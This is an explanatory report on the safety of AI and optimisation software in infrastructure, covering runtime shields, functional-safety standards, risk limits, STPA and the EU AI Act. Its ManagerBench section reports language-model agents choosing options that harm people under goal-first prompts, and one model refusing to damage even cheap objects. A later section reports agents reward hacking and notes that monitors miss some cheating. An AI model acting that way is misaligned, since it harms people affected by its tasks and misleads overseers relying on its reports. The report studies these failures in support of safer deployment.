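A *runtime shield* applies the limit after training instead. The controller proposes an action, the shield simulates the result, and the action goes ahead only if the predicted state is acceptable. Suppose the controller proposes to disconnect a power line that is at 60 percent of its capacity while another line is at 80 percent. If the simulation predicts that the second line would reach 105 percent, the shield blocks the action, regardless of its expected reward.

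There is some evidence that correcting a controller's unsafe actions before they take effect works better than penalising them in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe actions corrected in this way. It broke temperature limits much less often than one that relied on penalties.

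*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) splits control of a power grid between a learned policy and a lower layer that acts as a safety shield. The policy chooses from a short list of actions, either doing nothing or disconnecting a single line. The lower layer simulates that action one step ahead and does nothing instead if any line would exceed 98 percent of its capacity.

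Malik trained the controllers on a small grid and then forced a line out of service. The table shows averages over 20 such episodes, each lasting at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50 | 121% | none |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

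The shield roughly tripled the ordinary policy's survival, but peak loading still averaged 114 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Malik's description of safety as guaranteed at every step. This is probably because a shield can only block actions. If an outage has already overloaded a line, blocking a bad action and doing nothing leaves the line overloaded.

The two-level policy did far better, and the shield blocked only one of its actions every four episodes, so most of the improvement seems to come from the actions the policy proposed. Proposing fewer unsafe actions also makes the shield's errors matter less. If the simulation wrongly passed one unsafe action in a hundred, an unsafe action would get through about every 670 steps with the ordinary policy, or roughly every two days at five minutes a step, compared with about every nine months with the two-level policy.

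Malik next moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining. All of them kept it running for the full 200 steps, including the ordinary policy with no shield. Peak loading was 88 percent with that policy and 87 percent with the complete system. These results weaken the paper's conclusion that ordinary policies are too brittle for grid control, at least on this test, which lasted only a fortieth of an RL2Grid month. The paper also describes the larger grid inconsistently, giving it 118 nodes in one place and 59 lines in another, which is too few to connect that many nodes.

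### What a shield cannot see

Malik acknowledges that the shield misses overloads that develop slowly because it looks only one step ahead. For example, it would accept an action that leaves the busiest line at 97 percent of its limit. If demand then rose by 5 percent, the line would reach about 102 percent, and by then every available action might be unsafe.

The choice of limits matters just as much. A shield that checks only line loading would have been little use in Spain in April 2025. It would have allowed operators to reconnect lines because this reduced the power each line carried, even though it also raised the voltage. Such a shield would also allow power to be cut to a gas compressor, because a simulation of the power grid doesn't include the resulting loss of fuel.

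The simulation can be wrong even about things it includes. If a sensor reads low or a power line's rating is out of date, the shield will pass unsafe actions. Searching makes this worse, because a controller that tries thousands of actions and picks the best-scoring one that passes will tend to find cases where the simulation underestimates the risk. A shield that uses the same sensors and model as the controller is subject to the same errors, so it doesn't replace independent protection.

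### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a related design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the plant, with a simple, well-understood one as backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state it cannot recover from.

Suppose a server room must stay below 30°C. The backup takes b minutes to stop a rise in temperature, the monitor checks every c minutes, and the room warms by at most r degrees a minute. The monitor must then switch at

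30 − r × (b + c)

If r is 0.5, b is 6 and c is 5, that is 24.5°C. Checking every 30 seconds would raise it to 26.75°C and give the sophisticated controller more room to save energy. Unlike a shield, the monitor does not have to predict the effect of each action. It needs a reliable worst-case estimate and a working backup, and someone has to test the backup even though it rarely runs.

### Cooling Google's data centres

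The best-documented real deployment is in data-centre cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version controlled the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how that version worked.

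Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

The design had eight safeguards, several of which resemble a shield or Simplex. The software discarded low-confidence actions. If the software broke a limit, control switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could take over at any time, and conventional rules then ran the plant. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings.

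Efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30 percent better nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with the past can't rule out that other improvements contributed to the gain. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but do not report how often the safeguards had to act. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Google's earlier claim that the 2016 recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40 percent drew criticism because outsiders could not reproduce it.

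It is not certain that the data-centre system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a primary source showing that it did. But a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane described its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

### Two commercial buildings

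In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one. When they compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Both controllers broke the comfort and equipment limits at a similar, low rate.

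The controller allowed for its own uncertainty. Several neural networks each predicted, say, the highest water temperature an action would cause, and the action stayed in contention only if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

With a limit of 46°F and an α of 2, an action with a predicted temperature of 45°F and a spread of 0.3 passes, because 45 + 2 × 0.3 = 45.6. An action with a prediction of 44°F and a spread of 1.5 fails, because 44 + 2 × 1.5 = 47, even though its predicted temperature is lower. This is sensible, but networks trained on the same data can all agree on the same mistake.

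The old controller had followed fixed rules, so the records contained little information about what other actions would do. Networks trained on them often predicted energy use from weather and demand alone, without using the controller's actions at all. Their predictions matched the records well, so the usual accuracy checks did not reveal the fault, but a controller that relied on them would have had almost no information about the effects of its choices. The team caught the fault by changing one setting at a time (for example, the water temperature by half a degree) and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

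The limits were difficult to write down too. Building managers could recognise a violation, but they had never needed to list every limit in mathematical form. After months of discussion, the final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on later conditions such as temperatures. At times the limits on actions conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. The software could guarantee that it would meet the limits on actions but not those on later conditions, which depended on accurate predictions. A regional grid will probably need many more limits than this cooling plant.

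### Warmer water in AI data centres

Learned cooling has spread since then, though most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in one working data centre. Phaidra (2026), which Gao co-founded, announced results from data centres full of AI chips, whose power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Conventional controllers take three to five minutes to react because the coolant has to warm up first. Phaidra's controller monitors the chips' power use instead and responds in under ten seconds. In live tests, this made temperature overshoots 75 to 80 percent smaller.

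Phaidra then suggests running the cooling water warmer to save energy, which uses up the margin that the better control created. Suppose a surge in computing pushes the temperature 8°C above the target under the conventional controller and 2°C above it under the learned one. The operator can raise the target by 6°C and still have the same peak. But if the learned controller fails during a surge and the conventional one takes over, the peak will be 6°C above the old maximum, so the backup is no longer sufficient even though it still works. The chips slow down automatically to prevent heat damage, so the harm would mostly be lost computing. Using up the margin in this way would be much more dangerous with a hospital's cooling or a grid's voltage.

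### Language models that manage for a goal

Agents built on language models, by contrast, can usually describe the harm that a plan would do. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they act on that knowledge. Each scenario gives the model a goal, such as raising a farm's crop yield, and two options. One option meets the goal but harms people, for example by injuring workers, while the other is safe but performs worse. Amazon's managers faced a similar choice over pick rates.

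In a second set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk. This set identifies models that avoid anything described as harmful. The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios in the first set and 1,012 in the second, across eleven fields that include transport and manufacturing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

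| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score | Avoided harming people, goal-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23% | 90% |

The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters". Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose the harmful option almost every time. When asked directly which option was more harmful, the models largely agreed with human judges, so they recognised the harm but gave it too little weight. Dispatch instructions for infrastructure often resemble this goal-first prompt. For example, a manager who tells an agent to clear the backlog by six may not think to add that drivers still need their breaks.

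The scores date from August and September 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all those tested. The scenarios are also artificial. AI models wrote them, and many include a threat to shut down the tested model, which adds pressure. The model must choose between two options, so it cannot look for a third plan as a good manager would.

Some infrastructure decisions have no harmless option. In Texas in 2021, operators had to cut power to millions of people to save the grid. ManagerBench always provides a safe choice, so it can't show how a model would behave in such cases. A model that won't damage even a chair to reach its goal might well delay cutting power, and the Texas operators had only minutes to act.

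### Agents on infrastructure tasks

Tests of language-model agents on infrastructure tasks are hard to find, and most are simulations. In *LLMLight*, Lai and colleagues (2023) had language models choose which traffic got the next green light, and measured vehicles' travel times, queues and waiting times. Those measures leave out pedestrians, as many conventional signal objectives do. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending business, ordering stock and tracking deliveries. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

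The test closest to industrial control is *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for cooling a supercomputer with either reinforcement learning or language-model agents. It proposes a cautious move to real use, starting in simulation, then going to physical test equipment, a "shadow mode" in a working data centre, and finally a gradual handover of control. In shadow mode, the agent makes decisions from live data, but the software only records them for comparison with the existing controller's. This can expose obviously bad decisions at no risk. But because the agent's decisions are never carried out, shadow mode cannot show how the plant would have reacted or what the agent would have done next.

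Companies have been cautious so far. In October 2026 Aligned, a data-centre operator, began deploying Phaidra agents that staff can question in ordinary language. The agents look for early signs of faults and offer guidance but have read-only access to the equipment's data, according to *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026).

### How often agents cheat

An agent with more freedom might also satisfy the measure of success without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent rewarded for complying with Spain's old voltage rule could learn to ignore the voltage for a quarter of every hour.

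In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current agents across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of cases, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

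These figures describe agents in general and are not failure rates for a control room, but they do show that the choice of model matters a great deal. An agent with 20 chances to cheat in a day's work would take one about every six days at a rate of 0.8 percent, and about ten a day at 50.9 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reviews the agents' work may miss some cases. An infrastructure operator would have the same difficulty, and a cheating agent's reports would also look like good performance.

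## What functional safety practice requires

Engineers have run chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors with imperfect controllers for decades. They ask what would happen if a controller went wrong, and add equipment and procedures to keep the risk tolerable. They seldom try to prove that it will never go wrong. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on the added equipment and procedures working correctly.

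Engineers first list the *hazards*, or potential sources of harm, such as an overheated transformer, and decide how much risk is tolerable. They then assign *protection layers*, which are independent of normal control and act as the system approaches a dangerous limit. After verifying that each layer works, they write a *safety case*, which sets out the argument and evidence that the risk is tolerable.

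IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, ranks inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. This ranking appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For example, a truck depot whose chargers could never overload its transformer needs no device to prevent an overload. Optimisation often works against this ranking because it lets the depot put more chargers on the same transformer and rely on software to limit the load.

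### How much risk is tolerable

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publishes numerical guidelines. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these boundaries for one person's annual risk of death:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

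HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 people or more as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a crush in a stadium, so it may not suit a regional blackout either.

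If a risk falls between the two boundaries in the table, a company must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE treats *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* as the key ruling. The case was about whether to secure the roof and sides of a mine road, and the court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The comparison is weighted towards safety, so a company can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

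Suppose a device would halve a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death for each of 50 neighbours, and would last 20 years. It would prevent an expected 0.025 deaths. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit would be about £25,000. The company would probably have to fit the device if it cost £40,000, but not if it cost £1 million.

HSE calls its figures guidelines, and they rarely decide a case because most industries do much better than the figures. Average risks can also mislead. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million, but it was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the way industry uses such targets. A safety measure can also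 move a risk instead of removing it. One of HSE's examples is a fan that clears fumes from a workshop but may increase the risk to people outside, which would be collateral harm.

### Integrity levels and a rising demand rate

A *demand* is an occasion on which the protection has to act. If demands are rare and have nothing to do with the protection's own faults,

accident rate = demands per year × probability that the protection fails on demand

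IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. The table gives the bands for protection that is needed no more than once a year. For protection needed more often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

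Suppose a protection layer has a 0.005 probability of failing on demand, which is SIL 2, and there are 0.1 demands a year. The accident rate is then 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years. If an optimiser runs the plant nearer its limit and demands rise to one a year, the accident rate rises to one in 200 years, even though the protection layer has not changed. Restoring the old rate requires a failure probability of 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

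This can make a tolerable risk unacceptable. If an accident has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a particular neighbour, that person's annual risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's limit for the public.

More frequent testing is one way to improve the protection, because some faults stay hidden until the next test. If these faults arise at a rate of λ per year and the operator tests every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one such fault per century and one test a year, this probability is 0.005. Ten tests a year would, in theory, reduce it to 0.0005.

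Testing at intervals does not, however, remove *systematic* faults, such as a wrongly specified trip point, which cause a failure every time the relevant conditions arise. Each integrity level therefore comes with requirements for design and development as well as a target failure probability. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be calculated, but an operator that meets all the requirements may claim the target probability. This is a convention based on industrial experience.

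The operator could instead add a second layer that fails on no more than one demand in ten, or stop the optimiser from running so near the limit. Either way, the operator should subtract the cost from the optimiser's savings.

### Errors that affect both the optimiser and its protection

The formula above assumes that whatever causes a demand does not also disable the protection. A shared sensor breaks that assumption. Suppose one demand in 50 occurs because a thermometer reads too low, and the protection relies on the same thermometer. The protection will fail on all of those demands and on 0.005 of the rest. With 0.1 demands a year, the accident rate is

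0.1 × (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0025

or about once in 400 years instead of 2,000. Making the protection ten times more reliable would improve this only to about once in 490 years, because most of the remaining accidents come from the thermometer. A second thermometer would do far more good, provided it was not from the same faulty batch.

A shared forecast has the same effect. Wind cools power lines, so a grid company may let a line carry more power when it expects a strong wind. If the optimiser and the line's protective relay both take their limit from the same forecast, and the wind is weaker than predicted, the optimiser overloads the line and the relay does not trip. The optimiser also makes forecast errors matter more, because it sends the most power through the line when the forecast is most optimistic.

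Shared assumptions are harder to find because no device connects the two systems. A charging scheduler and its backup might both assume that nearby homes use little electricity at night. That assumption may be true when the depot opens but false five years later, after the neighbours have bought heat pumps and electric cars.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant AI systems less alike, including different teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Different teams may still produce systems with the same error if they train them on the same records. A simple device that measures the dangerous quantity directly, such as line temperature, and uses no forecast often provides the most reliable separation.

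### Verification and the safety case

To show with 95 percent confidence that a device fails on less than a fraction p of demands, an engineer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. That is 600 tests for p = 0.005 and 6,000 for p = 0.0005. A technician can run that many tests on a relay in a workshop, but hardly on a dispatcher's response to an alarm. No one can test a whole plant for accidents this way, because showing that they happen less than once in 2,000 years would take about 6,000 years of operation without an accident.

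This is one reason Winther and Fredriksen (2025) conclude in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a learned safety system. Engineers also need to know how it works inside, which is difficult with a large neural network.

A safety case breaks the problem into claims that people can check separately. For the plant with the optimiser, the main claim might be that accidents will happen less than once in 2,000 years. It rests on three further claims:

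- Demands occur no more than 0.1 times a year. The evidence is operating records.
- The protection fails on no more than 0.005 of demands. The evidence is tests and design reviews.
- No single error causes a demand and disables the protection. The evidence is wiring diagrams and a list of every data source.

Winther and Fredriksen recommend drawing such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format. Readers can then see immediately which parts of the argument a new optimiser puts in doubt. Operating records from before the change no longer support the claim about demands, although the tests of the protection are still valid. If the optimiser uses a new forecast, the claim about shared errors also needs rechecking.

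The people who write a safety case usually want the plant to run, which weakens the case. The IEC draft adds rules on how independent a system's verifiers, validators and auditors must be. In the UK, HSE inspectors assess some safety cases themselves, and the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out how they judge whether risks are low enough.

### Looking for harm when nothing is broken

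The methods described so far deal mainly with failures, but in many of the cases in earlier sections, the equipment caused harm while working as its designers intended. Two newer approaches address this kind of harm.

ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262, the primary safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults, while ISO 21448 adds "functional insufficiencies" in systems with complex sensors. For example, a camera has a functional insufficiency if it has no fault but cannot make out a pedestrian in low sun.

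The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, engineers can improve the design or restrict how the system is used. They search for unknown hazards by testing in varied conditions until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Waymo's backlog of requests for remote help in San Francisco is a good example of an insufficiency. Every waiting car would have passed an inspection for broken parts, and testing cars one at a time could not have revealed the backlog.

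The other approach, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), applies to any system with a controller, even if the controller is a person. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, and that broken parts are only one cause of inadequate control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back.

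Next they examine each command and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about and turn the answers into constraints. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a risk is within HSE's limits. But it can find problems that have no published failure rate.

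### STPA for an electric-truck depot

Suppose a depot charges 20 electric trucks overnight. Each charger draws up to 50 kW, and each truck needs 200 kWh for the next day. The depot shares a 1,000 kW transformer with nearby homes, which draw 400 kW on an ordinary night and 700 kW on a very cold one. A controller schedules each truck's charging to minimise the electricity bill over the eight hours when electricity is cheap.

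The losses to prevent include a transformer fire, trucks that cannot finish their routes, and a power cut in the homes. The table gives one unsafe action of each kind.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | How it could happen with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a command | The controller does not reduce charging when the homes' heating comes on. | It receives data from the depot's meter but not from the transformer. |
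| Giving a command | It starts all 20 trucks when the price drops, which takes the total load to 1,400 kW. | Its limit covers each charger but not their sum. |
| Wrong timing | It raises charging before the homes' evening demand has fallen. | It uses a forecast from a milder week. |
| Stopping too soon | It stops at 5 a.m., when the price rises, with some trucks half charged. | Its objective includes the price but not the next day's routes. |

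The transformer's fuse is a protection layer against only one loss. If it blows at the right moment, it prevents a fire but cuts power to every home the transformer supplies. An analyst studying equipment failures might count that as a success.

The analysis also shows that the depot cannot charge all its trucks on a very cold night, a conflict no software can resolve. On an ordinary night, the depot has 600 kW available for charging, or 4,800 kWh over eight hours, and needs 4,000 kWh. On a very cold night, it has only 300 kW, or 2,400 kWh, which is enough for 12 trucks. Managers have to decide before winter which eight stay behind. If they leave the choice to the controller, it may schedule trucks carrying medicine last and leave them uncharged.

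The table also implies that the controller should base its limit on live readings from the transformer, and that each charger should drop to 15 kW by itself if those readings stop for more than a minute. The depot then draws 300 kW, which is safe even on a very cold night, and each truck gets 60 percent of the charge it needs over eight hours.

### Standards for AI in late 2026

TR 5469, published in 2024, is still the main general guidance on AI in functional safety. It offers information and suggestions but sets no requirements. Its example classification has four main usage levels, shown here with infrastructure examples added.

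| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | A learned relay that decides when to disconnect a line |
| B | Used only to develop the safety-related system | A tool that helps design the relay |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser that changes how often the relay has to act |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function because of strict separation | A forecast that only the billing department uses |

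Most of the optimisers in earlier sections would be at level C if they used AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. Class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. Some existing standards forbid AI in safety functions.

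The next edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition, will refer to these classes. The 2025 draft covers Class I software directly, and Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on the final text of the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), but the edition is not yet out. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

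TS 22440 will turn much of TR 5469 into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. BSI, the UK standards body, explains that existing general standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that the part with examples was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document it relies on for Class II.

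Carmakers have more guidance because ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies found in operation as one source of safety requirements. A grid or warehouse operator could sensibly do the same without waiting for a standard.

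### The case for keeping AI outside the safety function

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that engineers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. To assure a learned system, engineers have to choose a type they can inspect, restrict its training or reject any output that a monitor does not recognise as acceptable. Each of these measures limits what the AI can contribute, and most of its benefits have little to do with safety functions. In a car, for example, AI can make cruise control smoother while radar and simple rules prevent collisions.

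Their preferred design keeps the existing protection and controller. A monitor switches between that controller and the AI, much as in the Simplex design.

This argument is strong and suits systems such as the truck depot well. However, Winther and Fredriksen treat unexpected AI behaviour that triggers the protection mainly as a reliability problem. They write that, for safety, engineers need only show that the AI and the monitor do not affect the safety function. The demand-rate example suggests that this is not enough, because accidents became ten times as frequent even though the protection was unaffected. If the monitor is needed to keep demands at 0.1 a year, the safety case depends on the monitor too.

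The design also needs a conventional alternative to AI. One substitute for camera-based lane assistance is a cable under the road, but it would be expensive to install across a whole network. AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving.

Some plants have no separate protection system and rely on the ordinary controller for safety. In these plants, engineers must show that the monitor will hand control to the ordinary controller in time, that this controller can recover the plant from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the system changes. In a warehouse, a monitor has minutes to act, but Spain's grid went from rising voltages to a blackout in about 90 seconds.

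Winther and Fredriksen say that the AI can keep learning in service, because the design does not depend on what happens inside the AI. TR 5469's example scheme, however, allows learning in operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. An optimiser that can change the demand rate is at level C, so it would have to finish learning before it enters service. TR 5469's stricter position seems better until operators have shown that the monitor works, because if the controller keeps changing, last year's demand count is a poor guide to next year's.

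### Harm that triggers no protection layer

Keeping AI outside the safety function does not protect people from harms that the safety function was never meant to prevent. TR 5469 defines harm broadly, including damage to health. But a safety function responds to a specific hazardous event, and noise, overwork and displaced traffic often build up without one. A relay would have no event to detect when an Amazon picker passes 1,940 picks, or when a navigation app triples a street's traffic while every car stays within the speed limit.

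*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviews 333 sources on AI in engineered systems for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It finds that measurable safety gains often come with new harms that technically focused assurance methods miss. These harms can take years to appear and may fall on different people from those who benefit. The review relies partly on news reports and other informal sources, so it does not show how common such harms are.

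HSE's limits on workplace exposure to hazardous substances are a useful model for slow harm. They apply to the average concentration in the air over a set period. A substance can have separate limits for eight hours and for 15 minutes, so that short peaks are limited even when the eight-hour average is low. One committee assesses the science, and where no safe level can be identified, another weighs health against cost. Both committees include employers and employees.

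A warehouse could limit picks in the same way, to 1,940 per shift and, say, 60 in any 15 minutes. Someone working at 350 items an hour would reach the shorter limit after about ten minutes, and the software would then stop assigning work for the next five. Reaching the limit is the event that a protection layer needs. A traffic counter could provide the same event for a residential street, but somebody has to pay for the counter, set the limit and have the power to make the app companies obey it.

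### Staged trials, fallback and near misses

A staged trial limits the harm that an untested optimiser can do. The depot could run its controller in shadow mode, then let it charge two trucks, then six and finally all 20, with a condition to meet before each step. Jefferson County's new bus plan had no phased start, so every mistake affected the whole district at once.

Short trials provide limited evidence of safety. After 90 nights without an overload, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 12 a year. A trial run from April to June also misses the very cold nights that matter most. Testers can partly make up for this by simulating winter demand, provided they have checked the simulation against real measurements, as TR 5469 advises.

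A manual fallback has to handle the full workload on a bad day, and Southwest's staff could not do that by hand. People also lose skills they do not use, and a dispatcher who approves a solver's plan every five minutes gets little practice in making one. Regular drills help, though 20 successful drills in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The depot's automatic drop to 15 kW is a better first response because it needs no skill and gives staff time to draw up a new schedule.

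Near misses provide evidence much sooner than accidents do. An operator cannot observe a change from one accident in 2,000 years to one in 200, but it can count the demands on the safety function that precede accidents. If the true rate of demands were still 0.1 a year, the probability of two or more in the first year would be only about 1 in 200. An operator that sees two should therefore assume that the optimiser has changed the rate, and restrict what the optimiser can do until someone finds out why. Counting smaller events, such as each time the transformer passes 95 percent of its limit, provides evidence even sooner.

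A successful trip can be misleading because it looks like good news. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises research on how a good safety record makes organisations complacent, so that they gradually move towards the limit of what is acceptable. An optimiser can move a system towards that limit in a week.

Some near misses never appear in the operator's own data. In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers could not get effective help from Waymo, and the cars' sensors could not have measured how much the delay affected the emergency services. Monitoring therefore also requires a way for outsiders to report problems and someone with the authority to act on their reports.

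## What laws and official guidance cover

Most rules on AI in infrastructure depend on what happens when the software fails. An optimiser that works as designed can fall outside these rules and still send too much traffic down a street or give a worker too much to do. Older laws often limit an outcome regardless of its cause, and some of them cover more cases than the AI rules do, even though they never mention AI.

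### The EU's test for a safety component

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must manage the risks, document the design and make human oversight possible. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Trains and aircraft come under their own product laws.

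Much infrastructure software is not subject to this test, because the Act covers only AI. Its preamble excludes programs that follow rules written entirely by people. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude software that merely speeds up established optimisation methods. A conventional dispatch solver or a signal formula like SCOOT's is therefore probably outside the Act, however much harm it does.

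Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a government must have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same charging controller could therefore be high-risk at a grid company but unregulated at a truck depot.

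In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The old definition included both tests but did not say what a safety function was. Two of the clauses the amendment added to Article 6 also concern safety components. One excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. The other keeps in any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers made the changes because providers could not tell from the old definition whether they were covered, and because it risked covering systems that posed little danger.

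According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that optimises a factory's energy use may fall outside the definition if its failure only wastes energy, while AI that detects overheating and shuts the plant down falls within it. The definition mentions property, but the new clause that brings optimisers back within it mentions only health and safety, so an optimiser that could wreck a transformer without endangering anyone might remain outside.

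Neither branch covers a system that does harm while working properly. Suppose an AI sets traffic lights to minimise drivers' delay and doesn't give slow pedestrians enough time to cross. A regulator could argue that this is a malfunction. The provider would answer that the software did what it was meant to do. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the disagreement.

The duties, however, cover more than the failures that can make a system high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. If the signal AI is high-risk because a failure could cause a crash, its provider must also consider the danger to slow pedestrians when the system is working properly. The provider of a system that doesn't qualify as a safety component doesn't have to assess these risks.

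Another entry in Annex III can cover warehouse software. It applies to AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour. This entry does not depend on what happens if the system fails, so an AI that flagged the slowest pickers could be high-risk even if it worked perfectly. But neither the Act nor the American quota laws set a maximum pick rate.

### Traffic lights in, grid forecasts out

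The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the test to specific systems. The table shows some of its examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety. |
| Analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes | No | It only provides insights. |
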